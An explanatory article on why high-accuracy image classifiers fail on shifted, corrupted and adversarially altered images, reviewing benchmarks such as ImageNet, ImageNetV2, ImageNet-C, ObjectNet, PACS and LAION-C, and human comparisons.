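# Why Accurate Vision Networks Fail on Shifted and Adversarial Images, and How Those Failures Motivated Explainable Deep Learning

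## What does it mean for a vision network to match people and still be brittle?

A vision network is a deep neural network that takes an image and outputs a label or a description. It is a program with many layers of simple arithmetic and millions of adjustable numbers. Hospitals use such networks to screen scans, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians. In 2015 the best of them began to make fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, the field's standard test of image recognition. Similar networks could still fail badly on images from an unfamiliar source. Researchers also found that changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice could make a network give an absurd answer. Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this discovery led many researchers to regard the networks' intelligence as "alien" and "brittle". Explainable deep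 learning, the research on methods that show people what a deep network's outputs depend on, developed in the same years.

High accuracy and brittleness look contradictory only until one sees how a network gets its score.

### Training and scoring a classifier

To train an image classifier, engineers collect photographs and pay people to label them with words such as "dog", "teapot" or "fire engine". They feed the photographs to the network in small batches. The network gives every possible label a score for each photograph, and a training program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have raised the right label's score. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes how Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained the first networks to beat the reported human error rate on ImageNet. They ran through 1.2 million photographs about 80 times,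 using a random crop of each photograph, flipping half of the crops left to right and slightly altering the colours. Training one network took three to four weeks on four or eight graphics processors.

This procedure doesn't specify which features of a photograph the network should use. Ears and fur help separate dogs from teapots, but so does a lawn if most of the dogs in the collection are standing on lawns.

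Engineers test a network on labelled photographs that they kept out of training, called the test set, and measure the share it gets wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions under which that share is a good estimate of the error on new images. The network must be independent of the test images, the test images must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The estimate then holds for further images from that distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat extrapolation to other collections of images as a separate inference that needs its own evidence.

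A little notation makes the limit exact. Let $P(x)$ be how often the image $x$ turns up in the source, and let $r(x)$ be the chance that the network's answer to $x$ is wrong. The test set estimates

$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,r(x),$$

an average of the errors, with each image weighted by how common it is. Images that the source never supplies have a weight of zero. The network could be wrong on every one of them and $R$ would be the same.

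Suppose that every dog in the source stands on grass and that nothing else does. A network that responds to dogs and a network that responds to grass will both get a perfect score, even on a test set ten times larger from the same source. An image of a dog on a carpet would distinguish them, but the source has none. In the 2018 lecture slides *Robustness and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Mądry put the assumption that training images and images in use share a distribution under the heading "The Big Lie of (Supervised) ML".

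### ImageNet and top-5 error

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, which its makers sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. It is best known for a yearly contest that began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers ran it. From 2012, entrants had about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images for checking their work, and the organisers scored them on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. To find candidate photographs, the organisers typed category names into image search engines, in English and several other languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. They gathered the validation and test images by the same method as the training images and split them at random.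 The contest therefore measured error carefully, but only on web photographs whose contents several people had agreed on.

Early results suggested that programs used cues besides the object itself. For very large objects, such as mosques, boathouses and steel arch bridges, the entries' best results were 96.4% accuracy at naming the object but only 73.4% when the program also had to mark where it was. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that such objects are easier to name because they tend to appear in front of distinctive backgrounds.

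Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which of the two the organisers wanted. The contest therefore allowed five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five answers matches, while top-1 error counts only the first answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out an odd consequence of this rule. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as a success, while a list with two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier and the street furniture behind the dog counts as a failure.

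The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010. It fell to 16.4% in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a large deep network, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google won with GoogLeNet.

### One annotator and 5.1%

To compare GoogLeNet with people, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each, and asked a person to choose five. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they did not know that the right category was on the list, so the comparison uses two people who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second person practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

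*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting AI tests, still gives 94.9% accuracy, the complement of the 5.1% error rate, as the human ceiling on ImageNet. That ceiling is hard to defend, because at least one of the two people was right on 97.6% of the 204 images they both labelled.

Kaiming He's group passed the human annotator's 5.1% in February 2015, with a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set. That result combined six networks; their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images. The margin over the annotator was 0.16 of a percentage point, and chance alone can move a 5.1% error rate by about a point in either direction in a sample of 1,500 images, so the result was effectively a tie. *Batch Normalization* (2015), from the same month, reported 4.82%, also from six networks. In December, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang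 and colleagues, 2015) reported 3.57% from a combination of much deeper networks, known as ResNets, which won that year's contest. That lead is too large for sampling error to explain, at least against this one annotator. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet with being the first to beat the human number, but He's group had already done so ten months earlier.

Kaiming He's group wrote in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. Russakovsky and colleagues' breakdown of mistakes supports this. The annotator's errors came mostly from gaps in knowledge: 37% were confusions between similar species or breeds (the contest has about 120 kinds of dog), and another 24% came from not knowing that a category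 existed. Of GoogLeNet's errors, 21% involved small or thin objects, 13% involved photographs with a colour or contrast filter, and 6% involved drawings, statues, plush toys and the like. The annotator made no errors on small objects or abstract depictions. The network and the annotator had similar error totals but made quite different mistakes, and some of the network's were on pictures that did not look like ordinary photographs.

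### A better comparison, in 2020

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the human experiment more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them first reviewed every distinct answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images and marked each one right or wrong. They found that about 18% of the ImageNet validation images had more than one correct label. With the valid labels listed for each image, they could ask for one answer instead of five guesses and count it as correct if it matched any label on the list.

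Five people then trained for two months, wrote a guide to the hard distinctions and consulted a dog show judge. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on 1,000 ImageNet images. The best network of 2020, trained on a billion Instagram photographs, scored 95.5%, and a 50-layer ResNet scored 84.2%. All five people outscored the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points. By this measure, the first claims of superhuman accuracy came about five years too early.

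All five labellers co-wrote the study, so they were not typical members of the public. Three had seen the test images during the relabelling, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. The two who had not seen the images scored 95.7% and 97.3%, so memory does not seem to explain the result. The best labeller was right on about 99% of the pictures of inanimate objects, against 95% for the best network. In the full experiment, there were only ten images out of 2,000 that all five people got wrong. Nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

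The other 1,000 images came from ImageNetV2, a new test set that several of the same researchers had built by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Each person's score changed by less than a point, while every network's score fell by 5 to 8 points. A network could therefore match a good human labeller on images from the source it was trained on, yet fall behind on images collected in nearly the same way.

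Accuracy has since risen further. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best networks reached about 97% on the multi-label version of the test. Reviewers found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, and that 40% were obviously wrong to a person. The labels now limit what the benchmark can measure. Annotators for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the categories and found that roughly 40% of the images had several valid labels and about 5% had no correct ImageNet label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) points out that top-1 accuracy on the old labels is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

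Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from the published comparisons that ImageNet ranks networks in roughly the right order for other image-classification tests, but that the accuracy figures themselves do not carry over to those tests. *BioBench* (2025) found that even the ranking has limits. Among networks above 75% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which include every serious recent one, the ImageNet score no longer predicted performance on scientific tasks such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures.

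### Domain shift and deliberate change

In the usual formal treatment, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, lay out, a domain is a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. It has two factors. $P(X)$ describes which images occur and how often, and $P(Y|X)$ describes which label goes with a given image. Domain shift, in the sense that matters for brittleness, is a change in the first factor alone:

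$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y|X) = P_{\text{use}}(Y|X).$$

*Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) calls the same condition covariate shift. An example is a car's vision network that was trained on daytime images and is used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Zhou and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any difference between the two joint distributions. That includes what *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) calls concept shift, a change in $P(Y|X)$, where the correct label for the same image changes. For example, a photograph of a soft, scone-like roll shows a biscuit in Atlanta but not in London, so no network could label it correctly for both cities from the image alone. When the correct labels do not change, a loss of accuracy is a failure of the network.

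In the sum from earlier, domain shift changes the weights $P(x)$ but not $r(x)$, which depends only on the network and the correct labels. Accuracy drops when weight moves onto images that the network already got wrong but the test set did not include. The drop can be enormous. Zhou and colleagues cite a person classifier from 2011, before deep networks became dominant, that scored 99.6% on its own dataset and 11.8% on another.

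Domain generalisation aims to train a model on one or more domains so that it performs well on a domain absent from its training data. Gilles Blanchard and colleagues formally posed the problem in 2011 for the automatic sorting of cells in blood samples. Samples differ from patient to patient, and a clinic cannot collect and label training data from each new patient before sorting their cells. In a typical test, researchers train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then score it on sketches.

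Domain shift usually happens by accident, as when the weather changes or a hospital buys a new scanner. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. In the best-known case, which Buckner retells, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that no person could see. The attacker starts from an image $x$ that the network gets right and looks for a change $\delta$, within a fixed size limit, that makes the network get $x+\delta$ wrong. Test error reflects average performance, while an attack tests the worst case. $R$ averages over images as they naturally occur, but an attacker needs only one misclassified image close to $x$, however unlikely that image is to occur naturally. A network can therefore have a very low test error even if nearly every test image is close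 to one that it gets wrong.

Protecting a network against either adversarial or shifted images does not necessarily help with the other. Shankar and colleagues surveyed the work on adversarial examples in 2020 and noted that nobody had shown its methods to remove the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of a network's output shows which features of the input the output depended on, so that a person can predict which changes to the input would change the answer. Suppose a small child points at a van and shouts "postman!", and when her father asks how she knows, she points to the red paint. She is right about this van, but her father can now predict that she will also shout "postman!" at a red fire engine.

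## How much accuracy do vision networks lose on unfamiliar kinds of images?

The loss depends on how different the images are from the training images and how broad the network's training was. Before 2021, when most networks learned from ImageNet alone, they lost about 12 percentage points on new photographs from the same website as ImageNet's, and 40 or more on photographs of household objects in odd positions. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images lose much less on the same tests, partly because they are more robust and partly because their training data already contain pictures like those in the tests.

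### A second ImageNet test set

For years, researchers compared network designs on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so a design could rank higher just by suiting those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building ImageNetV2, the replica test set that Shankar's group later used to compare networks with people.

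The researchers collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, that users had uploaded in about the same years as those in the original validation set. Then they showed online workers grids of 48 pictures, which included both new and original ones, and asked them to click on every picture of a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who clicked on it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers picked ten new pictures so that the selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

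Under the usual scoring, which allows one answer and accepts one label per image, networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. In top-5 accuracy, the best network dropped from 96% to 90%, close to the best contest entry of 2013. With 10,000 test images, chance could account for only about one point of these drops.

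The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Overfitting to the old test, at least in its usual form, was therefore not the cause, since it should have most hurt the newest networks, whose designers had tuned them against the old images for longest. Recht and colleagues found a better explanation by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. Networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test on the pictures that workers had selected most often, and 3.2 points lower on pictures that at least 70% of the workers who saw them had selected. The labels were correct in every case, so small differences in how easy the pictures were could move average accuracy by 14 points.

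Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then showed that the matching itself was flawed. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins rigged to land heads. If you flip each coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones but are still fair. Ten workers' clicks are also a noisy measurement. The unfiltered Flickr pool contained many mediocre pictures, and some of them got high click counts by chance.

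A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency, with distribution $p_1(s)$ in ImageNet and $p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$ in the unfiltered pool. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the "matched" test set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that set the shape of the Flickr distribution. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the first weight is 10/14. About 29% of the new test set would then look like unfiltered Flickr. Only an infinite number of workers would remove the bias completely.

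Engstrom's group had 40 workers judge each picture and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Most of the drop came from pictures that hurried workers found a little harder to recognise, and much less came from the pictures being new. Recht's group had suspected roughly this, although they thought they had controlled for it. The networks were still more sensitive to the change than people were, since trained people lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on the same pictures.

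### Noise, blur and snow

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by corrupting the original ImageNet photographs. It has 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Under the test's rules, researchers should not train on these corruptions, so that the test measures how well a network handles corruptions it hasn't seen before.

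Fog hides more of a picture than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for different kinds of damage are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. For a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at strength $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50, the 50-layer ResNet, made 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet. On clean pictures it made 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%). Its advantage was smallest on pictures that looked as if they were seen through frosted glass, where it made 89% as many errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors caused by the damage, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50. They also made short sequences in which a picture slides sideways one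 pixel at a time or gets slightly brighter with each frame, and networks changed their answers surprisingly often from one frame to the next.

At least as of 2018, people recognized distorted images much better than vision networks did. *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, compared people in a laboratory with three well-known networks as they sorted the same distorted images into 16 everyday categories. The study collected about 83,000 human answers. People were more accurate on nearly all of the twelve kinds of distortion tested, and the gap grew as the distortions became more severe.

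Geirhos's group then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind, but the skill did not carry over to others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, even though both look like television static. A high score on distorted pictures can therefore reflect only that the training data contained the same distortion.

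### New rooms, new cameras, new hospitals

A vision network in use is more likely to be given a photo of an ordinary object in an unusual place than an artificially damaged image. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph things in their own homes, with instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A photo might show a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. The collection has 50,000 photos in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared categories, the networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

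Ali Borji objected in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021) that the ObjectNet comparison was too harsh because the networks were given whole scenes, in which the object could be small and surrounded by other things. Giving them only the part of each image containing the object improved their performance by around 20 to 30%, but Borji still concluded that they did very badly on ObjectNet.

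Networks also lose accuracy on wildlife pictures from unfamiliar locations. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona (2018) studied pictures from camera traps, which stay fixed in one place and take a picture when something moves. They trained a network on pictures from some locations in the American Southwest and tested it on new pictures from the same locations and from others. It got about 19% wrong at familiar locations and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut these errors to about 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

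*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (John Zech and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on. It used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because the Indiana data included few cases of pneumonia.

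The higher number somewhat overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH, and a network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients only by source, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech's group sampled the training data so that both sources had the same rate of pneumonia, the network performed about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two training sources.

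The study made five comparisons between home and outside hospitals, and the outside score was significantly lower in three. Scores don't always drop at a new hospital, but you can't tell from the home hospital's score whether they will.

### Training on three kinds of picture and testing on a fourth

Researchers in domain generalisation try to prevent such drops, and they usually test their methods on PACS, which Da Li, Yongxin Yang and colleagues introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). PACS has 9,991 pictures of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. They come in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

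Researchers leave each style out of training in turn, test the network on it, and average the four scores. Sketches are a particularly hard test because they have no colour and little surface detail.

By 2020 there were many specialised methods for keeping networks accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. Some penalise a network during training if a picture's style can be identified from the network's internal numbers. Each new method was published with a table in which it beat the older ones, but the tables were hard to compare because the experimenters had used different networks and put different amounts of effort into tuning them.

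Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, retested the methods under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, covers seven collections of images, including PACS and the camera-trap pictures. They gave every method the same kind of network and the same number of randomly chosen settings. They also tested ordinary training, which pools all the pictures and minimises the average error, and tuned it as carefully as the rest. No specialised method beat it by more than one percentage point on average.

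Ordinary training matched the specialised methods, but it did not solve the problem of unfamiliar images. On PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, its accuracy was 97.2% when photographs were left out of training, 84.7% for paintings, 80.8% for cartoons and 79.3% for sketches. On camera-trap images from locations outside the training data, its accuracy averaged only about 46%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warned that researchers can cheat by accident when they choose a method's settings. Choosing them requires some labelled pictures, and if those pictures come from the missing style, the test no longer measures accuracy on an unfamiliar style. They argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings without such pictures. The 97.2% for photographs is open to a similar doubt, because the DomainBed networks had already trained on ImageNet, which consists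 almost entirely of photographs, before they saw any of PACS.

### Effective robustness

A network can do better on unfamiliar images simply because it is better at recognising things. To separate the two, Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness: the accuracy under shift beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy predicts. For a network $f$,

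$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the scores of many ordinary networks. It gives a network's expected accuracy on the new images, based on its accuracy on the old ones.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had already fitted a straight line that does this job:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\times\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2.$$

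ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original images, so the line predicts $1.11\times78.3-20.2=66.7\%$ on the new ones. It actually scored 67.0%, which gives it an effective robustness of 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. ResNet-152 was 23 points more accurate than AlexNet on the new images, and all of that advantage came from its higher general accuracy.

Taori's group tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that nearly all of them lay close to the line. Robustness to artificial damage, such as blur, rarely carried over to natural changes, such as a new set of photographs. Recht and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, where a network trained to resist adversarial changes fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks. Most of the few networks above the line had been trained on far more data, and even these closed only a small part of the gap.

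### What web-scale training changed

In 2021 one network, CLIP, scored well above the line. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the web. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match, so it needs no labelled ImageNet photographs.

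The best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Their scores on other tests differed widely.

| Test images | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Paintings, toys, sculptures and similar | 37.7 | 88.9 |

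Recht et al.'s linear fit between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer test set of similar photos, predicts that a network scoring 76.2% on ImageNet will score 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 and CLIP both score 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 came within 0.1 points of the prediction, while CLIP exceeded it by 5.7 points, a margin called effective robustness. On sketches, CLIP was 35 points more accurate than ResNet-101.

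However, sketches are common on the web, so CLIP had probably trained on many of them, whereas they were a new kind of image for ResNet-101. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran two studies to measure how much this exposure mattered, both using LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned web images.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than that test picture's nearest match in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP network trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but remained well ahead overall, so near-copies of the test pictures do not explain CLIP's advantage.

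CLIP networks did less well in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), for which Mayilvahanan's group separated LAION by style. One training set contained only natural photographs, and another only drawings, paintings and other renditions. Networks trained on one style lost much of their advantage on the other. The group concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

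The two results are compatible. Deleting the pictures closest to a test sketch of a dog still leaves thousands of other sketches in the collection, including sketches of dogs, and a network can learn from these how sketches depict objects. If every sketch is removed, the network has to generalize from photographs alone, and CLIP is not much better at this than its predecessors. Web-scale training is a good solution for someone who wants software to label sketches, but it leaves open how the same network would do on a kind of picture that the web doesn't contain.

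### LAION-C

Measuring this loss requires images that are rare even among hundreds of millions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) first showed that ImageNet-C's images are no longer rare enough. They searched LAION, a large collection of web images, and found many noisy, blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They then designed six distortions strange enough to be scarce online. To check this, they used a network's internal features to compute a standard measure of the distance between two image collections. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

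They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, producing more than 130,000 test pictures. They set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than guessing, so average scores near 100% should not be expected. They tested 58 networks and 19 university students. The students gave 11,400 answers in a darkened booth, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds and then having two seconds to click one of 16 icons. High scores earned a cash bonus.

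Here are the average scores over all five strengths. The last column gives the best of the 18 models for which the study lists every score.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best listed model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws it in short, bent line segments | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
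| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and pulls the colours apart | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Overall, the best network, the large EVA-G, scored 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and using the best person's score on each distortion raises the human result to 55.2%. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people were clearly ahead in Geirhos's experiments seven years earlier. The older kind of network is still far behind, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone scoring 19.9%.

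This is good evidence that broad training does more than make the test images familiar, but it has limits. Although the distortions were new, the underlying photographs came from ImageNet's validation set. Many of the networks had finished their training on ImageNet, so the objects, camera angles and backgrounds were very familiar to them. The people also saw the images only briefly. And the networks outperformed people most on distortions that hide most of the object, such as stickers, which cover about 92% of it at full strength. Li's group suspect that the networks then use the visible parts of the background, a form of the shortcut learning that helps to explain many other failures.

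The networks may handle hidden objects well because some of them train by filling in missing patches of pictures, which would make covered objects less unfamiliar to them than they seem. The results do not fit this explanation neatly, since a large BEiT network, which also trains on missing patches, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

ViT-H, a large network trained on two billion web images, scored 99.8% on clean pictures from the 16 categories but 24.6% on Stickers. Stickers was also hard for people, who averaged 29.1%. To check that the task was possible, the researchers trained the same network on 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its score rose to 67.4% on Stickers and reached between 80.6% and 97.8% on the other five distortions. The distorted pictures therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, but the network couldn't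 use it before the extra training.

Li's group also tested two multimodal models, general-purpose systems that take both text and images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, better than the average person and slightly below the figure for the best person. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current systems would do.

### Do networks and people fail on the same pictures?

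Error consistency measures how far two observers' mistakes fall on the same pictures, after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84%, then $\kappa=(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.5$. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict.

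On LAION-C, error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They may be right, but 0.4 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people do not agree perfectly with each other either. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) cite an error consistency of about 0.39 between one person and another on an older set of distorted pictures. LAION-C has no comparable figure because each picture was shown to only one person.

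The older pictures do allow a direct comparison. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 networks with people on 14 sets of them. They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, because amounts of blur and noise have no common scale. They also left out pictures so degraded that people were guessing, because agreement on those would mean nothing. They measured error consistency, and also how often a person and a network gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

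Networks trained on images together with text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Among the others, convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNets, failed more like people on mildly distorted pictures, while vision transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and compares them with one another, failed more like people on badly distorted ones. For some severe distortions, the error consistency of convolutional networks with people fell almost to zero. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

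All 31 networks are older types, so the result doesn't show how the latest multimodal models compare. Xu and colleagues argue that a system that fails where people fail is easier to predict. A radiologist who finds an X-ray hard to read will check the software's answer more carefully, but has no such warning when the software fails on X-rays that look easy.

### Easy pictures and current models

Current multimodal models still make mistakes on pictures that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some in text and some with images. For one image, models had to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group had no steam rising from them. For another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come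 in sets of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get every repeat and every variant in a family right, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model, which scored 92.4%, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once, since a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

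Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had already got wrong, so the failure rates are not typical of everyday use. The exam also doesn't strictly test domain shift, since mugs and neon signs are ordinary subjects. It does show that a model with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on closely related questions about a picture.

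Scores were much lower on other tests from 2026 because they focused on tasks that require careful looking. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 puzzles, such as counting the connected regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer versions have replaced the models tested, and scores on visual puzzles have been rising quickly.

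Counting was still a weak point in November. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested basic visual skills in GPT-6 Astra and other models, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and every model failed on more than half of the counting questions. A gap in one company's training data is an unlikely explanation when models from competing companies all fail on the same questions. Models with higher overall scores were sometimes worse at particular skills, as when GPT-6 Astra trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

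## How can a change too small to notice flip a network's answer?

A vision network calculates its answer from every pixel value in an image, often more than 100,000 of them. An attacker who can work out which way to adjust each value can make changes that are individually invisible but add up to a large change in the answer. Random noise of the same strength has almost no influence on the answer because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out.

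### The first attacks

People were fooling learning programs before deep networks became dominant. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the research back to 2004, when computer scientists got past spam filters by altering the e-mails. The early researchers did not look for the smallest change that would work. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues did, using photographs and deep networks, and found that it could be too small to see.

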